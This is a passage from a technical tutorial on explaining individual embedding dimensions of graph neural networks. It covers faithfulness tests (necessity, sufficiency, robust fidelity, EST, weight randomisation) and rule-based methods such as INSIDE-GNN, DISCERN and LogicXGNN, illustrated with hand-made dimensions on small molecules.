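But each entry is the node's value on a dimension times its value on a feature, up to a scale factor shared by all entries. For a node with $y = (2, 1)$, a degree feature of 0.8 and a clustering feature of 0.6, the rows are (0.72, 0.54) and (0.36, 0.27). Degree exceeds clustering by the same ratio in both rows, because that ratio depends only on the node's features. So a single node's Explain matrix cannot show that one dimension tracks degree and another tracks clustering.

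Comparing a dimension's values across many nodes can show whether it simply tracks degree. Over the nine atoms of nitrobenzene, the correlation with degree is 0.53 for A and 0.35 for B. Both correlations are misleading, since A follows oxygen neighbours and B carbon neighbours. They still differ between A and B, though, and a dimension that simply tracked degree would have a correlation close to 1.

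Shafi and colleagues also propose XM, which adds two terms to the training loss of an existing method. One is meant to make each column of the Explain matrix sparse, and the other to make its rows orthogonal. Before the matrix is rescaled, the two terms work out as

$$\sum_i |E_{ij}| = \frac{f_j}{\|f\|} \cdot \frac{\sum_i |y_i|}{\|y\|}, \qquad \Big|\sum_j E_{ij}E_{lj}\Big| = \frac{|y_i\, y_l|}{\|y\|^2}$$

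The features only scale the first term, and they cancel out of the second. Both terms push a node's embedding towards having a large value in a single dimension, but neither determines which feature that dimension should represent.

They tested XM on six networks with DGI and GMI, which are GNNs, and with SDNE and LINE. Link prediction stayed within 2% of the original methods on average. They measure quality by the nuclear norm, the sum of the Explain matrix's singular values, which fell from about 8 to 1.6 for SDNE on a network of emails. They take this to mean that two separate patterns are now enough instead of eight, but a matrix with seven columns can't contain eight independent patterns. This one contains a single pattern, or at most two after they rescale its entries to run from 0 to 1. The norm more likely fell because more of the matrix's entries are near zero. The GNNs also received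 the seven features as inputs, so a dimension that tracks one of them may be little more than a copy.

In biology, researchers can label dimensions with existing names for what genes do. Doria-Belenguer, Xenos and colleagues (2024), in *The axes of biology*, matched the axes of protein-network embeddings to terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological functions. They projected each term onto the axes, repeated this with 100,000 random reassignments of terms to genes, and kept the matches that were stronger than chance after correcting for the number of axes. The embeddings came from DeepWalk and matrix factorisation, not from GNNs. When the matrix factors were non-negative and at right angles to each other, 59% of the axes for human proteins matched at least one term, compared with 88% for DeepWalk. But terms on the same axis were more closely related, with 3.1 times the similarity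 expected by chance, compared with 2.1 times for DeepWalk.

Thirteen axes of the human embedding combined terms that the catalogue treats as unrelated. One joined the regulation of integrins, proteins that attach cells to their surroundings, with signalling by Rap proteins, which are known to affect that attachment. Doria-Belenguer and colleagues found that all the connections were documented in humans for seven axes and in other species for three more. They found no direct support for the remaining three but judged them biologically plausible. Plausible explanations are easy to find once the terms are known, so those three are better treated as hypotheses to test experimentally. An axis without any term is equally hard to interpret, because fewer than half of the genes in the human network had an annotation.

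## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computes, and plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows the subject. A chemist can judge plausibility by looking at the bonds an explanation highlights, but judging faithfulness requires changing the graph and measuring the dimension again. Most published experiments measure a prediction instead, as Xie and colleagues did for TAGE.

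### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Let $z_k(G)$ be the value of dimension $k$ for graph $G$, and let $S$ be the set of bonds that an explanation names. Necessity is the drop in the value when we remove $S$. Sufficiency is the share of the value that survives when we keep only $S$:

$$\mathrm{Nec}_k(S) = z_k(G) - z_k(G - S), \qquad \mathrm{Suf}_k(S) = \frac{z_k(S) - z_k(\varnothing)}{z_k(G) - z_k(\varnothing)}$$

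All atoms stay in place, and $z_k(\varnothing)$ is the dimension's value when no bonds are left. A dimension that counts carbons is 6 for nitrobenzene with or without bonds, so every explanation would look fully sufficient if we didn't subtract $z_k(\varnothing)$. For A and B, $z_k(\varnothing)$ is 0.

With sum pooling, nitrobenzene starts at A = 1 and B = 6:

| Part | A without it | A with only it | B without it | B with only it |
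|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both N–O bonds | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| One N–O bond | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C–N bond | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Six ring bonds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All nine bonds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Removing both N–O bonds lowers A from 1 to 0 and leaves B at 6. Removing the C–N bond leaves A at 1, even though that bond also involves the nitrogen. A single N–O bond is as necessary as the pair, because A depends on both oxygens, but it is not sufficient. The whole molecule passes the necessity and sufficiency tests for both dimensions, so these tests, like task fidelity, need a limit on the size of the part being tested.

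A correct explanation can also fail the necessity test when the graph contains a second copy of the substructure it identifies. With maximum pooling, A is 1 for 1,4-dinitrobenzene, which has two nitro groups, and stays 1 after one group loses its N–O bonds. Keeping only that group's bonds also gives 1, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test.

Specificity asks whether the removal moves this dimension more than others. The natural format is a table with one row per explanation and one column per dimension. Here it is for nitrobenzene, with the 45-degree mixtures A′ and B′ added, as a percentage drop from each starting value:

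| Bonds removed | A | B | A′ | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both N–O bonds | 100% | 0% | 14% | −20% |
| Six ring bonds | 0% | 100% | 86% | 120% |

The N–O bonds are specific to A and the ring bonds to B. Both parts affect A′ and B′, so neither part fully explains either mixture. Percentages become unstable when the starting value is near zero, so for many graphs it is safer to divide each drop by the dimension's standard deviation over the dataset. If several dimensions carry near-copies of the same feature, their columns will change together, and the explanation applies to the group as a whole.

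Xie and colleagues published tables of this shape for tasks. On their protein network, an explainer trained for one protein function scored 0.223 on a second function, close to the 0.242 scored by the second function's own explainer. In the opposite direction, the second function's explainer scored 0.097 on the first function, compared with 0.345 for the first function's own explainer. High scores away from the diagonal are worth investigating because they can mean that two outputs rely on the same part of the graph.

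### Random parts of the same size

A drop of 1 in A is hard to interpret without knowing how removing other bonds changes A. Nitrobenzene has 11 connected pairs of bonds. Removing any of the three pairs that meet at the nitrogen brings A to 0, while removing any of the other eight leaves it at 1. The necessity test therefore can't distinguish the two N–O bonds from an N–O bond plus the C–N bond. The sufficiency test distinguishes them, because only the two N–O bonds keep A at 1 on their own.

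The comparison is less informative for a large explanation. Nitrobenzene has 21 connected parts with six bonds, including the ring. Removing the ring lowers B by 6, but removing one of the other 20 lowers it by 5.1 on average, because any six of the nine bonds include at least half of the ring. Sufficiency separates them better, since B is 6 when only the ring is kept and 3.1 on average when only one of the others is kept. If the explanation is connected, the random parts should be too, because removing scattered bonds breaks a molecule into more pieces.

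In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) studied networks that produce explanations along with their predictions, and compared those explanations with a completely uninformed baseline. The results gave little reason to call such networks faithful by design.

### Removal makes unusual graphs

Taking bonds out of a molecule usually produces something the network never met in training, and its response there may have nothing to do with its response to real molecules. Two more hand-made dimensions show how badly this can go:

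$$D(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \#\text{neighbours of } v), \qquad E = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v B(v) - 3\sum_v D(v)\Big)$$

D is 1 at an atom with no bonds and 0 at any other. It is 0 everywhere in a connected molecule of two or more atoms, so E equals sum-pooled B for every such molecule. Removing the two N–O bonds of nitrobenzene leaves two oxygens with no bonds, which raises the sum of D to 2 and lowers E from 6 to 0. The test therefore makes E appear to depend entirely on the nitro group, although the group has no effect on E in real molecules. Comparison with random parts reveals the mistake here, because removing any of five of the other ten connected pairs of bonds also lowers E to 0.

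Deleting the oxygen atoms together with their bonds leaves E at 6. Since the graphs leave out hydrogen, the result is also the graph of a real molecule, aniline. But deleting atoms changes the divisor in mean pooling, so mean-pooled B rises from 6/9 to 6/7 even though no ring atom has changed. The distortion is larger in tests of sufficiency. If we keep only the nitrogen and its two oxygens, mean-pooled A rises from 1/9 to 1/3, so the part appears to retain 300% of the value. Dividing by the original number of atoms corrects this, as does measuring the node values before pooling.

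A more general fix is to replace the part with something else so that the result is still an ordinary graph, as in the matched pairs of molecules used earlier. Some evaluations of predictions instead retrain the network on damaged graphs, but that doesn't suit tests of a single dimension, because retraining can change what the dimension responds to.

### Deleting a bond or silencing it

"Removing a bond" can mean deleting it from the graph and letting the network recompute everything that depends on the graph, or leaving it in the graph and setting the messages along it to zero. Both methods give the same result for A and B, but not for a GCN, which scales its messages by node degree.

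Deleting a bond from a GCN's input also changes the messages along neighbouring bonds, because a GCN multiplies the message between nodes $u$ and $v$ by $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, where $d$ is the degree. In nitrobenzene, the ring carbon attached to the nitrogen has three neighbours and the next ring carbon has two, so the factor between them is $1/\sqrt{12} = 0.29$. Deleting the C–N bond raises it to $1/\sqrt{9} = 0.33$, which scales up the messages between these two carbons by 15% even though the bond between them is still there. Silencing the C–N bond, which zeroes its messages but keeps the degrees the same, leaves the factor at 0.29.

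Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that deleting an edge and silencing its message give the same result if two conditions hold in every layer: adding a zero message never changes the aggregate, and removing one edge never changes the weights on the others. A plain sum meets both conditions. A mean fails the first because silenced neighbours still count in its divisor, while degree scaling and attention fail the second. The proof shows that the node vectors match after every layer, so the result applies to each dimension of an embedding as well as to the predictions.

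Across every possible removal on a small graph with untrained networks, the largest difference between the two methods was 0 for the sum-based GIN, 0.41 for a mean-aggregating network, 0.61 for a GCN and 0.72 for an attention network.

They then trained networks on nine datasets and used integrated gradients to rank the edges in two ways, one based on deleting edges and the other on silencing them. To score a ranking, they removed the top 10% to 50% of edges and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. The choice of removal method could matter, and the results were usable, for 11 combinations of dataset and network. In ten of these, the comparison between the two rankings depended on the removal method, and in nine, each ranking did better under the method it was based on. All nine GIN controls agreed to within 0.00001. An explainer can therefore look better than a rival just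 because the test removes edges the same way it does.

According to Di Mauro and colleagues, the GNNExplainer in the PyG library silences messages, so it is easy to mix the two methods by following it with a test that deletes edges. The right method depends on the question. Deletion shows what the network would compute for a molecule without the bond, while silencing helps identify which messages carried the value.

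The software also stores each bond as two directed edges. A depends on the two edges that lead from the oxygens into the nitrogen, but not on the two in the opposite direction. For a claim about a chemical group, the bond is the sensible unit. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated both directions as one bond, the result for one dataset changed from no clear effect to a clear one.

### Removing only some of the explanation

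Before this distinction received much attention, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, had tackled the problem of unusual graphs. In MUTAG, they point out, the supposed explanation of a mutagenic molecule is a nitro group with two edges, and a network trained on whole molecules has never seen those two edges alone. Their robust fidelity makes smaller changes. With a dimension in place of their class probability, it is

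$$\mathrm{Fid}_{+} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_k(G) - z_k(G - R_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{-} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_k(G) - z_k(S + R_{\alpha_2}(G - S))\big]$$

where $R_\alpha$ picks each edge with probability $\alpha$. They set $\alpha_1$ to 0.1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.9, so about a tenth of the edges disappear each time. A good explanation has a high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and a $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ near 0.

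For A on nitrobenzene, the two N–O bonds have a $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ and a $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ of 0. A single N–O bond scores 0.10 on both, which correctly shows that it is an incomplete explanation.

To test the measure, Zheng and colleagues used four benchmarks where a known motif determines the label. They spoiled the correct explanation step by step, dropping up to 90% of its edges and adding up to 90% of the others. The score should fall as the explanation gets further from the motif, which would give a rank correlation of −1. These are the correlations for removing the whole explanation and for removing a tenth of it:

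| Benchmark | GCN, whole | GCN, tenth | GIN, whole | GIN, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust fidelity ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of eight cases and in exactly the reverse order in the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that dataset. A deeper problem is that the experiment judges a measure by its agreement with the motif that the dataset's designers used to determine the label. A network can reach the right label in another way, and a faithful explanation should then differ from the motif.

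Smaller changes can also produce unusual graphs. Breaking just one N–O bond disconnects an oxygen atom from the rest of the molecule. For dimension E, the N–O bonds get a $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ of 0.60 and two adjoining ring bonds get at most 0.42, so the ranking is still wrong.

### Explanations with padding

Robust fidelity has another weakness, which *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves for necessity measures generally. If a test removes the whole explanation, or removes each of its edges with a fixed probability, irrelevant edges in the explanation don't lower its score. For example, an explanation containing all nine bonds of nitrobenzene gets the same score for A, 0.19, as one containing only the two N–O bonds.

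Azzolin and colleagues fix this by removing a set number of edges from each explanation, with the number chosen once for the whole dataset. Suppose that number is one bond, picked at random. If the explanation is the two N–O bonds, A always falls to 0, so the average drop is 1. If the explanation is the whole molecule, the average drop is 2/9. They also tested this on an artificial dataset by enlarging explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. Necessity rose from 18 to 21 out of 100 under robust fidelity, but fell from 54 to 34 under their version.

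The same paper proves that two faithfulness measures can differ by the full range of their scale, depending on which changes to the graph each one permits. A faithfulness score therefore can't be interpreted without a description of those changes.

It also has a discouraging theorem about explaining whole networks. An explanation is strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. For a network that gives different graphs different outputs, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph-level output is the entire graph. A single dimension can have a smaller one because much of the graph may not affect it. If we only allow removals, the two N–O bonds are a strictly faithful explanation of A on nitrobenzene. Removing any of the other seven bonds leaves A at 1, and removing either N–O bond changes it.

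### How many wrong explanations the tests catch

Another way to check a test is to run it on explanations known to be wrong. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues did this with self-explainable networks in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026). In these networks, one part selects a piece of the graph and another predicts the label from that piece alone.

One dataset consists of graphs with red and blue nodes, and the label depends on which colour is more common. Each graph also has one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The part of the model that selects the explanation can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on only the green node for one label and the violet node for the other. The predictions are then always right, even though the explanations never include the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

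They trained three kinds of network to do this on four datasets. Accuracy stayed close to normal in most cases. Then they gave each test up to 50 altered graphs per explanation and counted how many explanations it rejected. The table has the range over the three kinds of network, and a perfect test would score 100%:

| Test | Coloured nodes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | 15–27% | 4–5% |
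| Keep only the explanation | 12–32% | 21–70% |
| Keep it, remove random other edges | 0–11% | 70–75% |
| Keep it, swap the rest for another graph's | 0–3% | 99% |
| Keep it, try many larger parts (EST) | 48–49% | 94–97% |

Removing the explanation catches few unfaithful explanations because the predicting part does depend on its green or violet node. Keeping only the explanation can also miss them. When only the green node is left, there are no red or blue nodes, and the selecting part breaks the tie in favour of green. The prediction therefore stays the same, even though removing some of the red nodes would have changed it.

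The last test in the table, which Azzolin and colleagues introduced and call the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), looks for such cases. For a dimension it becomes

$$\mathrm{EST}_k(S) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} \big|z_k(G) - z_k(G')\big|$$

The two N–O bonds score 0 for A because A stays at 1 whichever of the other seven bonds remain. The six ring bonds score 1, so EST rejects them as an explanation of A. EST tends to be too strict. For dimension E, keeping only the ring bonds leaves three stray atoms and lowers E from 6 to 0, so EST would reject the ring bonds even though they are the right explanation for every real molecule. EST also can't detect when an explanation is padded with unnecessary bonds, so it complements the fixed-number necessity test.

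Networks also gave wrong explanations when nobody had tried to make them do so. On MUTAG, two kinds of network trained in the usual way classified 78–81% of molecules correctly, but EST rejected 65% of the explanations from one kind and 75% from the other. These explanations highlighted individual atoms that had little to do with the label, rather than functional groups.

An explainer for a frozen embedding is less prone to this failure because a frozen dimension can't learn a code. In a self-explainable network, the explainer and the predictor train together and can settle on one. The rejection rates still show that passing a single removal test is weak evidence of faithfulness.

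### Randomising the weights

Every test so far changes the graph. Another test is to change the network and check whether the explanation changes too. For nitrobenzene, a rule that colours every bond to an oxygen gives exactly the right explanation of A, but the rule doesn't use the network, so it would colour the same bonds for B and for a network with random weights.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods for explaining image networks depend little on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the explanations before and after. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced nearly the same pictures even when every weight was random. Those pictures resembled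 the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image.

After randomisation, a picture of the integrated gradients scores still showed the bird from the input photograph, but the signs of the scores no longer agreed with the original ones. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the input. This effect was strongest for inputs with many zeros. One-hot atom features are almost all zeros, so it is better to compare their scores as signed numbers than as pictures.

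The test for a dimension is to randomise every layer up to the embedding, explain the same position in the embedding again and compare the two rankings of bonds. Comparing rankings from two differently randomised networks shows how much rankings differ when they should have nothing in common. Randomising only the last few layers is not enough, because even a good explainer then produces somewhat similar results. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that this happens in an image network because some activation statistics stay almost unchanged. It also notes that noisy explainers score well. Colouring bonds at random would easily pass, so although the test can reveal a bad explainer, passing it doesn't prove that an explainer is good.

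### Predicting the dimension on unseen graphs

A global description should allow someone to predict the dimension's value for a new graph without running the network. Take three descriptions of A: that it counts nitro groups; that it counts atoms fitting the formula "(nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours) or at least three oxygen neighbours"; and the full rule, which also gives the size of the response at each atom. None of these five molecules has appeared so far:

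| Molecule | A, sum | Nitro groups | Atoms fitting the formula | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitromethane | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,3-Dinitrobenzene | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nitroglycerin | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Benzenesulfonic acid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Urea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R² | | −0.68 | 0.59 | 1 |

Despite its name, nitroglycerin has three nitrate groups and no nitro group. Counting nitro groups gives an R² below 0, which is worse than always guessing the average. The formula picks out the right atoms but doesn't count a nitrate double. The test graphs should again include near misses and a random sample of the graphs the network will be used on.

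Whoever predicts the dimension's values should not have seen them, and a verbal description needs a fixed rule for converting it into numbers beforehand. Otherwise, someone who sees that the value for nitroglycerin is 6 may interpret "responds to nitro groups" too generously. As with matching, running the same procedure on an untrained network gives the baseline score that the explanation should exceed.

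### Repeating the work over training runs

Testing 5,000 graphs on one network gives a precise result for that network but doesn't show whether other networks behave the same way. Di Mauro and colleagues trained each type of network from ten random starts at each of four depths, and tested up to 50 graphs on each trained network. They counted only ten independent results per dataset and network type, one for each start. On one dataset, the average effect was positive in two-layer networks and negative in deeper ones, a difference they would have missed by testing a single network.

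Having few runs also limits what a significance test can show. If every run points in the same direction, the exact two-sided test used here gives a p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.002, for ten runs, but 2/32, or 0.06, for five. The test needs at least six runs to reach the usual level of 0.05.

The graphs used to pair dimensions between runs, as in the stability check described earlier, should be separate from those used to check whether the description predicts the values. With 128 dimensions to choose from, the best match will look good by chance on the graphs used to select it.

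Explainers that start from random values also need to be run more than once, even for a single network. GNNExplainer often ranked the edges of the same graph quite differently from one random start to the next, and in a pilot study Di Mauro and colleagues could not confirm a stable ranking even with 1,600 training steps.

### Why agreement with chemistry is not enough

When no correct explanation is available for comparison, researchers often check an explanation against expert knowledge, as Xie and colleagues did for the BACE-1 prediction. Agreement with experts is a reason to take an explanation seriously, but it shows only that the explanation fits known chemistry, and the network may have computed the same prediction in a different way.

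Azzolin and colleagues trained networks whose explanations closely matched the ones people had marked as correct, even though the predictions also relied on attributes that the explanations left out. Anyone scoring these networks by agreement with experts would have rated them highly.

A faithful explanation of A on dimethyl carbonate must include the three C–O bonds at the central carbon. This explanation accurately shows that the dimension responds to the wrong thing, though a chemist who expects a nitro detector would mistake this for an error by the explainer.

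Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, used integrated gradients to examine a GNN weather model's forecast for Hurricane Laura. The model predicted the temperature at one location well, and the most important input was the temperature there six hours earlier. It predicted rainfall badly, and the most important inputs were temperature and pressure patterns high in the atmosphere, with moisture and wind contributing little. This explanation makes little meteorological sense, but it may correctly describe how the model produced its forecast. Lucatelli and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. Discarding explanations because they look wrong would remove those that reveal a network's errors.

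### What to report

A claim that dimension $k$ detects substructure $S$ needs at least the following, given here with the answers for "A detects nitro groups":

1. The network, the layer, the pooling, and whether the value comes before or after the activation function. For A, this is a one-layer network with sum pooling, after the ReLU.
2. A definition of $S$ that a program can check, and the threshold for a response. A nitro group is a nitrogen with exactly two oxygen neighbours, neither of which has another neighbour. The threshold for A is 0.5.
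3. The method of removal: bonds or atoms, deleted or silenced, in one direction or both, and with which divisor if the pooling is a mean. Here it is bonds, deleted in both directions.
4. Necessity and sufficiency measured on the dimension itself, next to the averages for random connected parts of the same size. On nitrobenzene these are 1 and 100% for the N–O bonds, against 0.2 and 0% for the other ten pairs.
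5. The effect of the same removal on the other dimensions. B does not change.
6. How often the dimension responds to graphs without $S$, including near misses. Of the three molecules in the running example for which A is positive, two have no nitro group.
7. The accuracy of predictions on unseen graphs, next to the score for an untrained network. Counting nitro groups gives an R² of −0.68 on the five new molecules, which is bad enough to make the second score unnecessary.
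8. The number of training runs in which a matching dimension passed, or a statement that the claim covers one trained network. A is a hand-made formula, so the claim covers only that.

A passes the fourth and fifth items, which is as far as most published explanations go, and fails the sixth and seventh.

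## Using combinations of dimensions when single ones fail

A dimension that fails these tests may still carry part of a clear property, with other dimensions carrying the rest. Two more hand-made dimensions show how:

$$P(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big([v \text{ is N}]\big), \qquad Q(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\#\text{O neighbours of } v - 1\big)$$

P is positive at every nitrogen, including the one in the ring of nicotinic acid. Q is positive at every atom with at least two oxygen neighbours, including the carboxyl carbon of benzoic acid. Each alone is a poor detector of nitro groups, but the two are positive together only at nitrogens with at least two oxygen neighbours, as in a nitro group.

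Researchers combine dimensions in two main ways. Some look for sets of dimensions that are positive at the same node, which only makes sense if the network's axes are special compared with other directions in the embedding space. Others look for weighted sums of dimensions, which also work when the embedding can be rotated freely.

### Sets of dimensions that are active together

*On GNN explanability with activation rules* describes INSIDE-GNN, a 2022 method that first turns one layer's embeddings into a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each node and a column for each dimension. An entry is 1 if the dimension is above zero at that node. An activation rule pairs a set of dimensions with a class that the network predicts, such as {P, Q} → mutagenic. A node activates the rule if its entry is 1 for every dimension in the set, regardless of the other dimensions. The rule's support is the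 set of graphs that contain such a node and that the network assigns to that class.

Twenty dimensions allow about a million sets, so the method needs a score that picks out the interesting ones. It first works out how surprising each 1 in the table is, given how often each dimension is active and how many dimensions are active at each node. Among all the probability tables that match these totals, it takes the one with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond the totals. With $p_{vk}$ as the resulting probability that dimension $k$ is active at node $v$, the information content of a rule with dimensions $A$ is

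$$\mathrm{IC} = \sum_{G \in \text{support}} \max_{v} \sum_{k \in A} -\log_2 p_{vk}$$

where $v$ runs over the nodes of $G$ that activate the rule. Long rules easily collect a high information content but are hard to interpret, so the method divides by a description length of $0.6|A| + 1$. It then subtracts the same ratio for graphs of the other class, with weights that correct for unequal class sizes.

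The paper's worked example has four small graphs and six dimensions. Dimensions 1 and 6 are active together in two graphs, both of class 1. Their probabilities are 0.72 and 0.34 in the first graph and 0.99 and 0.47 in the second, so the information content is 0.47 + 1.56 + 0.01 + 1.09 = 3.13 bits. Dividing by the description length of 2.2 gives a score of 1.42. There is nothing to subtract, because no node in the other two graphs activates the rule.

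The example seems to contain a mistake. Dimension 1 is active at only 5 of the 21 nodes, yet it has the highest probabilities in the paper's table, which apparently lists the dimensions from most to least active instead of in numerical order. Matching the probabilities to the right dimensions gives about 3.85 bits and doesn't affect the method.

After INSIDE-GNN finds the best rule, it sets the probabilities of the entries that the rule explains to 1. Those entries then add nothing to the scores of later rules, so the next rule has to explain some new entries.

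### What the activation rules explain

The experiments used GCNs with three layers of 20 dimensions each on six datasets. BA2 consists of artificial graphs with either a five-node cycle or a five-node "house". Aids, BBBP and Mutagen contain molecules, and DD and Proteins contain protein structures. The search kept up to ten rules per layer and class, for a total of 20 to 60 per network.

Together the rules captured most of what the networks' decisions depended on. A decision tree given only the number of nodes activating each rule matched the network's decisions on 86% to 98% of test graphs.

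To explain a single prediction, INSIDE-GNN removes the nodes that activate a rule, along with their edges, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A second version removes only the ten edges closest to those nodes. These are the average drops, next to the best result from any of four other explainers:

| Dataset | Share of graph removed with the nodes | Drop, nodes | Drop, ten edges | Drop, best other explainer |
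|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagen | 27% | 0.582 | 0.458 | 0.293 |
| BBBP | 13% | 0.362 | 0.304 | 0.212 |
| Aids | 10% | 0.175 | 0.160 | 0.089 |
| DD | 23% | 0.490 | 0.296 | 0.233 |
| Proteins | 57% | 0.359 | 0.092 | 0.096 |
| BA2 | 99.8% | 0.342 | 0.220 | 0.206 |

On BA2, the node version removes almost the whole graph, so its score is meaningless. With ten edges, INSIDE-GNN still does better on the three molecular datasets and DD, and about the same on the other two.

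Even this comparison favours INSIDE-GNN, because it reports the rule with the largest drop for each graph. A method that can choose among dozens of candidates after seeing their scores will do well even if the candidates are mediocre. A fairer comparison would let every method choose from the same number of candidates, including random ones.

The rules also do badly on sufficiency. On Aids, keeping only the nodes that activate the rule and their edges lowered the predicted probability by 0.767, so the prediction depended mostly on other parts of the graph.

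A rule such as "dimensions 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 are active" still has to be translated into a description of the nodes that activate it. INSIDE-GNN searches for a description that separates these nodes from others, much as concept search does for single dimensions. The example rule fired in 474 BA2 graphs that the network classified as houses and in 16 that it classified as cycles. The best description was a node that has two neighbours and is in no triangle, but has a neighbour in one. This fits a bottom corner of the house. Message passing can't detect triangles in general, so the network probably relies on a proxy such as the degrees of nearby nodes.

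On Mutagen, the translations included a nitrogen with two oxygens, a nitrogen with two hydrogens and a chain of six carbons. All three are fragments of groups that chemists associate with mutagenicity.

Activation rules can't require a dimension to be inactive. P and Q are also both active at the nitrogen of methyl nitrate, so {P, Q} matches nitrates as well as nitro groups. To exclude nitrates, a rule would have to require that a third dimension, one that responds to three oxygen neighbours, be zero. The paper suggests adding such conditions in future work.

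### Searching for a graph that fits a rule

One can also build a small graph that activates a rule, instead of describing the nodes that activate it. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2022) do this with a method called DISCERN in *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations*. The method needs a measure of how closely a graph's embedding matches a rule, and they tried three.

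Cosine similarity compares the embedding with a list that has a 1 for each dimension in the rule and a 0 for the rest. Cross-entropy adds up the logarithms of the embedding's values on only the rule's dimensions. The third measure is this cross-entropy minus the highest cross-entropy the same graph reaches on any rule. All three first cap the embedding's values at 1.

The choice between cosine similarity and cross-entropy can change how well an embedding scores against a rule. A nitrogen bonded to one carbon has the embedding (1, 0), and a nitro nitrogen has (1, 1). For a rule that contains only P, cosine similarity gives the first a perfect 1 and the second 0.71, because Q is active in the second but isn't in the rule. Cross-entropy gives both 0, its highest possible value.

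A graph can match a rule and still be chemically unrealistic, so DISCERN adds a realism score. The score is higher when the graph's pairs of bonded elements and the number of bonds at each atom are common in the dataset.

The number of possible graphs is far too large to try them all. DISCERN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to decide which to try. It builds a graph one edge at a time. To judge a partial graph, it completes the graph with random edges, scores the result and credits that score to every partial graph along the way. It then continues from the partial graph $t$ with the highest value of

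$$\frac{M_t}{n_t} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log N_t}{n_t}}$$

where $M_t$ is the total score credited to $t$, $n_t$ is the number of visits to it, and $N_t$ is the number of visits to the graph it grew from. The first term favours partial graphs that have led to good results, and the second favours those that the search has hardly tried. With limits of about six nodes and ten edges, 5,000 rounds took 20 to 50 seconds per rule.

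Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared methods by the distance between a graph's embedding and the rule's list of ones and zeros. DISCERN had the smallest distance on all six datasets, for example 3.47 on Mutagen, against 3.90 for a search through subgraphs of real molecules. But the distances are large. On BA2, the best average was 4.59, while an embedding with all 20 dimensions inactive, at zero, is at most √20 = 4.47 from any rule. The distance probably reflects very large values more than dimensions that fail to activate. Counting how many of a rule's dimensions each graph activates would be more informative.

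In a more worrying published example, for a rule closely tied to mutagenicity, cross-entropy led to part of an amine group (NH₂), the third measure to ammonia, and cosine similarity to a vinylidene group, which contains no nitrogen. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that all three occur in toxic compounds, but a chemist who saw only one of them would describe the rule differently depending on which it was. For another rule, two of the measures produced a hydrogen atom with two bonds.

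Representing a rule with a single graph also loses some information. On Mutagen, removing the nodes that activate a rule lowered the predicted probability by 0.582, while removing the part that matched a generated graph lowered it by at most 0.366.

### Adding the shape of the neighbourhood

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, avoid generating graphs by keeping track of where in the data each pattern occurs. Their method has four steps:

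1. Train a decision tree to predict the network's decisions from its mean-pooled embeddings. The tree selects a few informative dimensions and a threshold for each.
2. Apply the same thresholds to the node embeddings, so that each node gets a short list of ones and zeros. Combine this list with a code for the shape of the node's receptive field, ignoring node features. Each combination is a predicate, and a graph satisfies it if at least one of its nodes does.
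3. Train a second decision tree to predict the network's decisions from the predicates. Its branches are rules such as "has predicate 3 and lacks predicate 7".
4. For nodes with the same shape but different thresholded values, train a third tree to tell them apart by their input features. This turns a predicate into a statement about atoms.

Suppose the first tree selects A with a threshold of 0.1 in the running example. Six atoms in the six molecules have three neighbours and so have the same shape. A is above the threshold at the nitrogens of nitrobenzene and methyl nitrate and at the central carbon of dimethyl carbonate, and below it at the carboxyl carbon of benzoic acid and at two ring carbons. The last tree could separate the two groups with the rule "is nitrogen, or all three neighbours are oxygen".

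The rule fits all six atoms but is not quite right. It predicts a response at the nitrogen of trimethylamine, but A is 0 there because that nitrogen has three carbon neighbours. Concept search produced the same error, also because no molecule in the data ruled it out.

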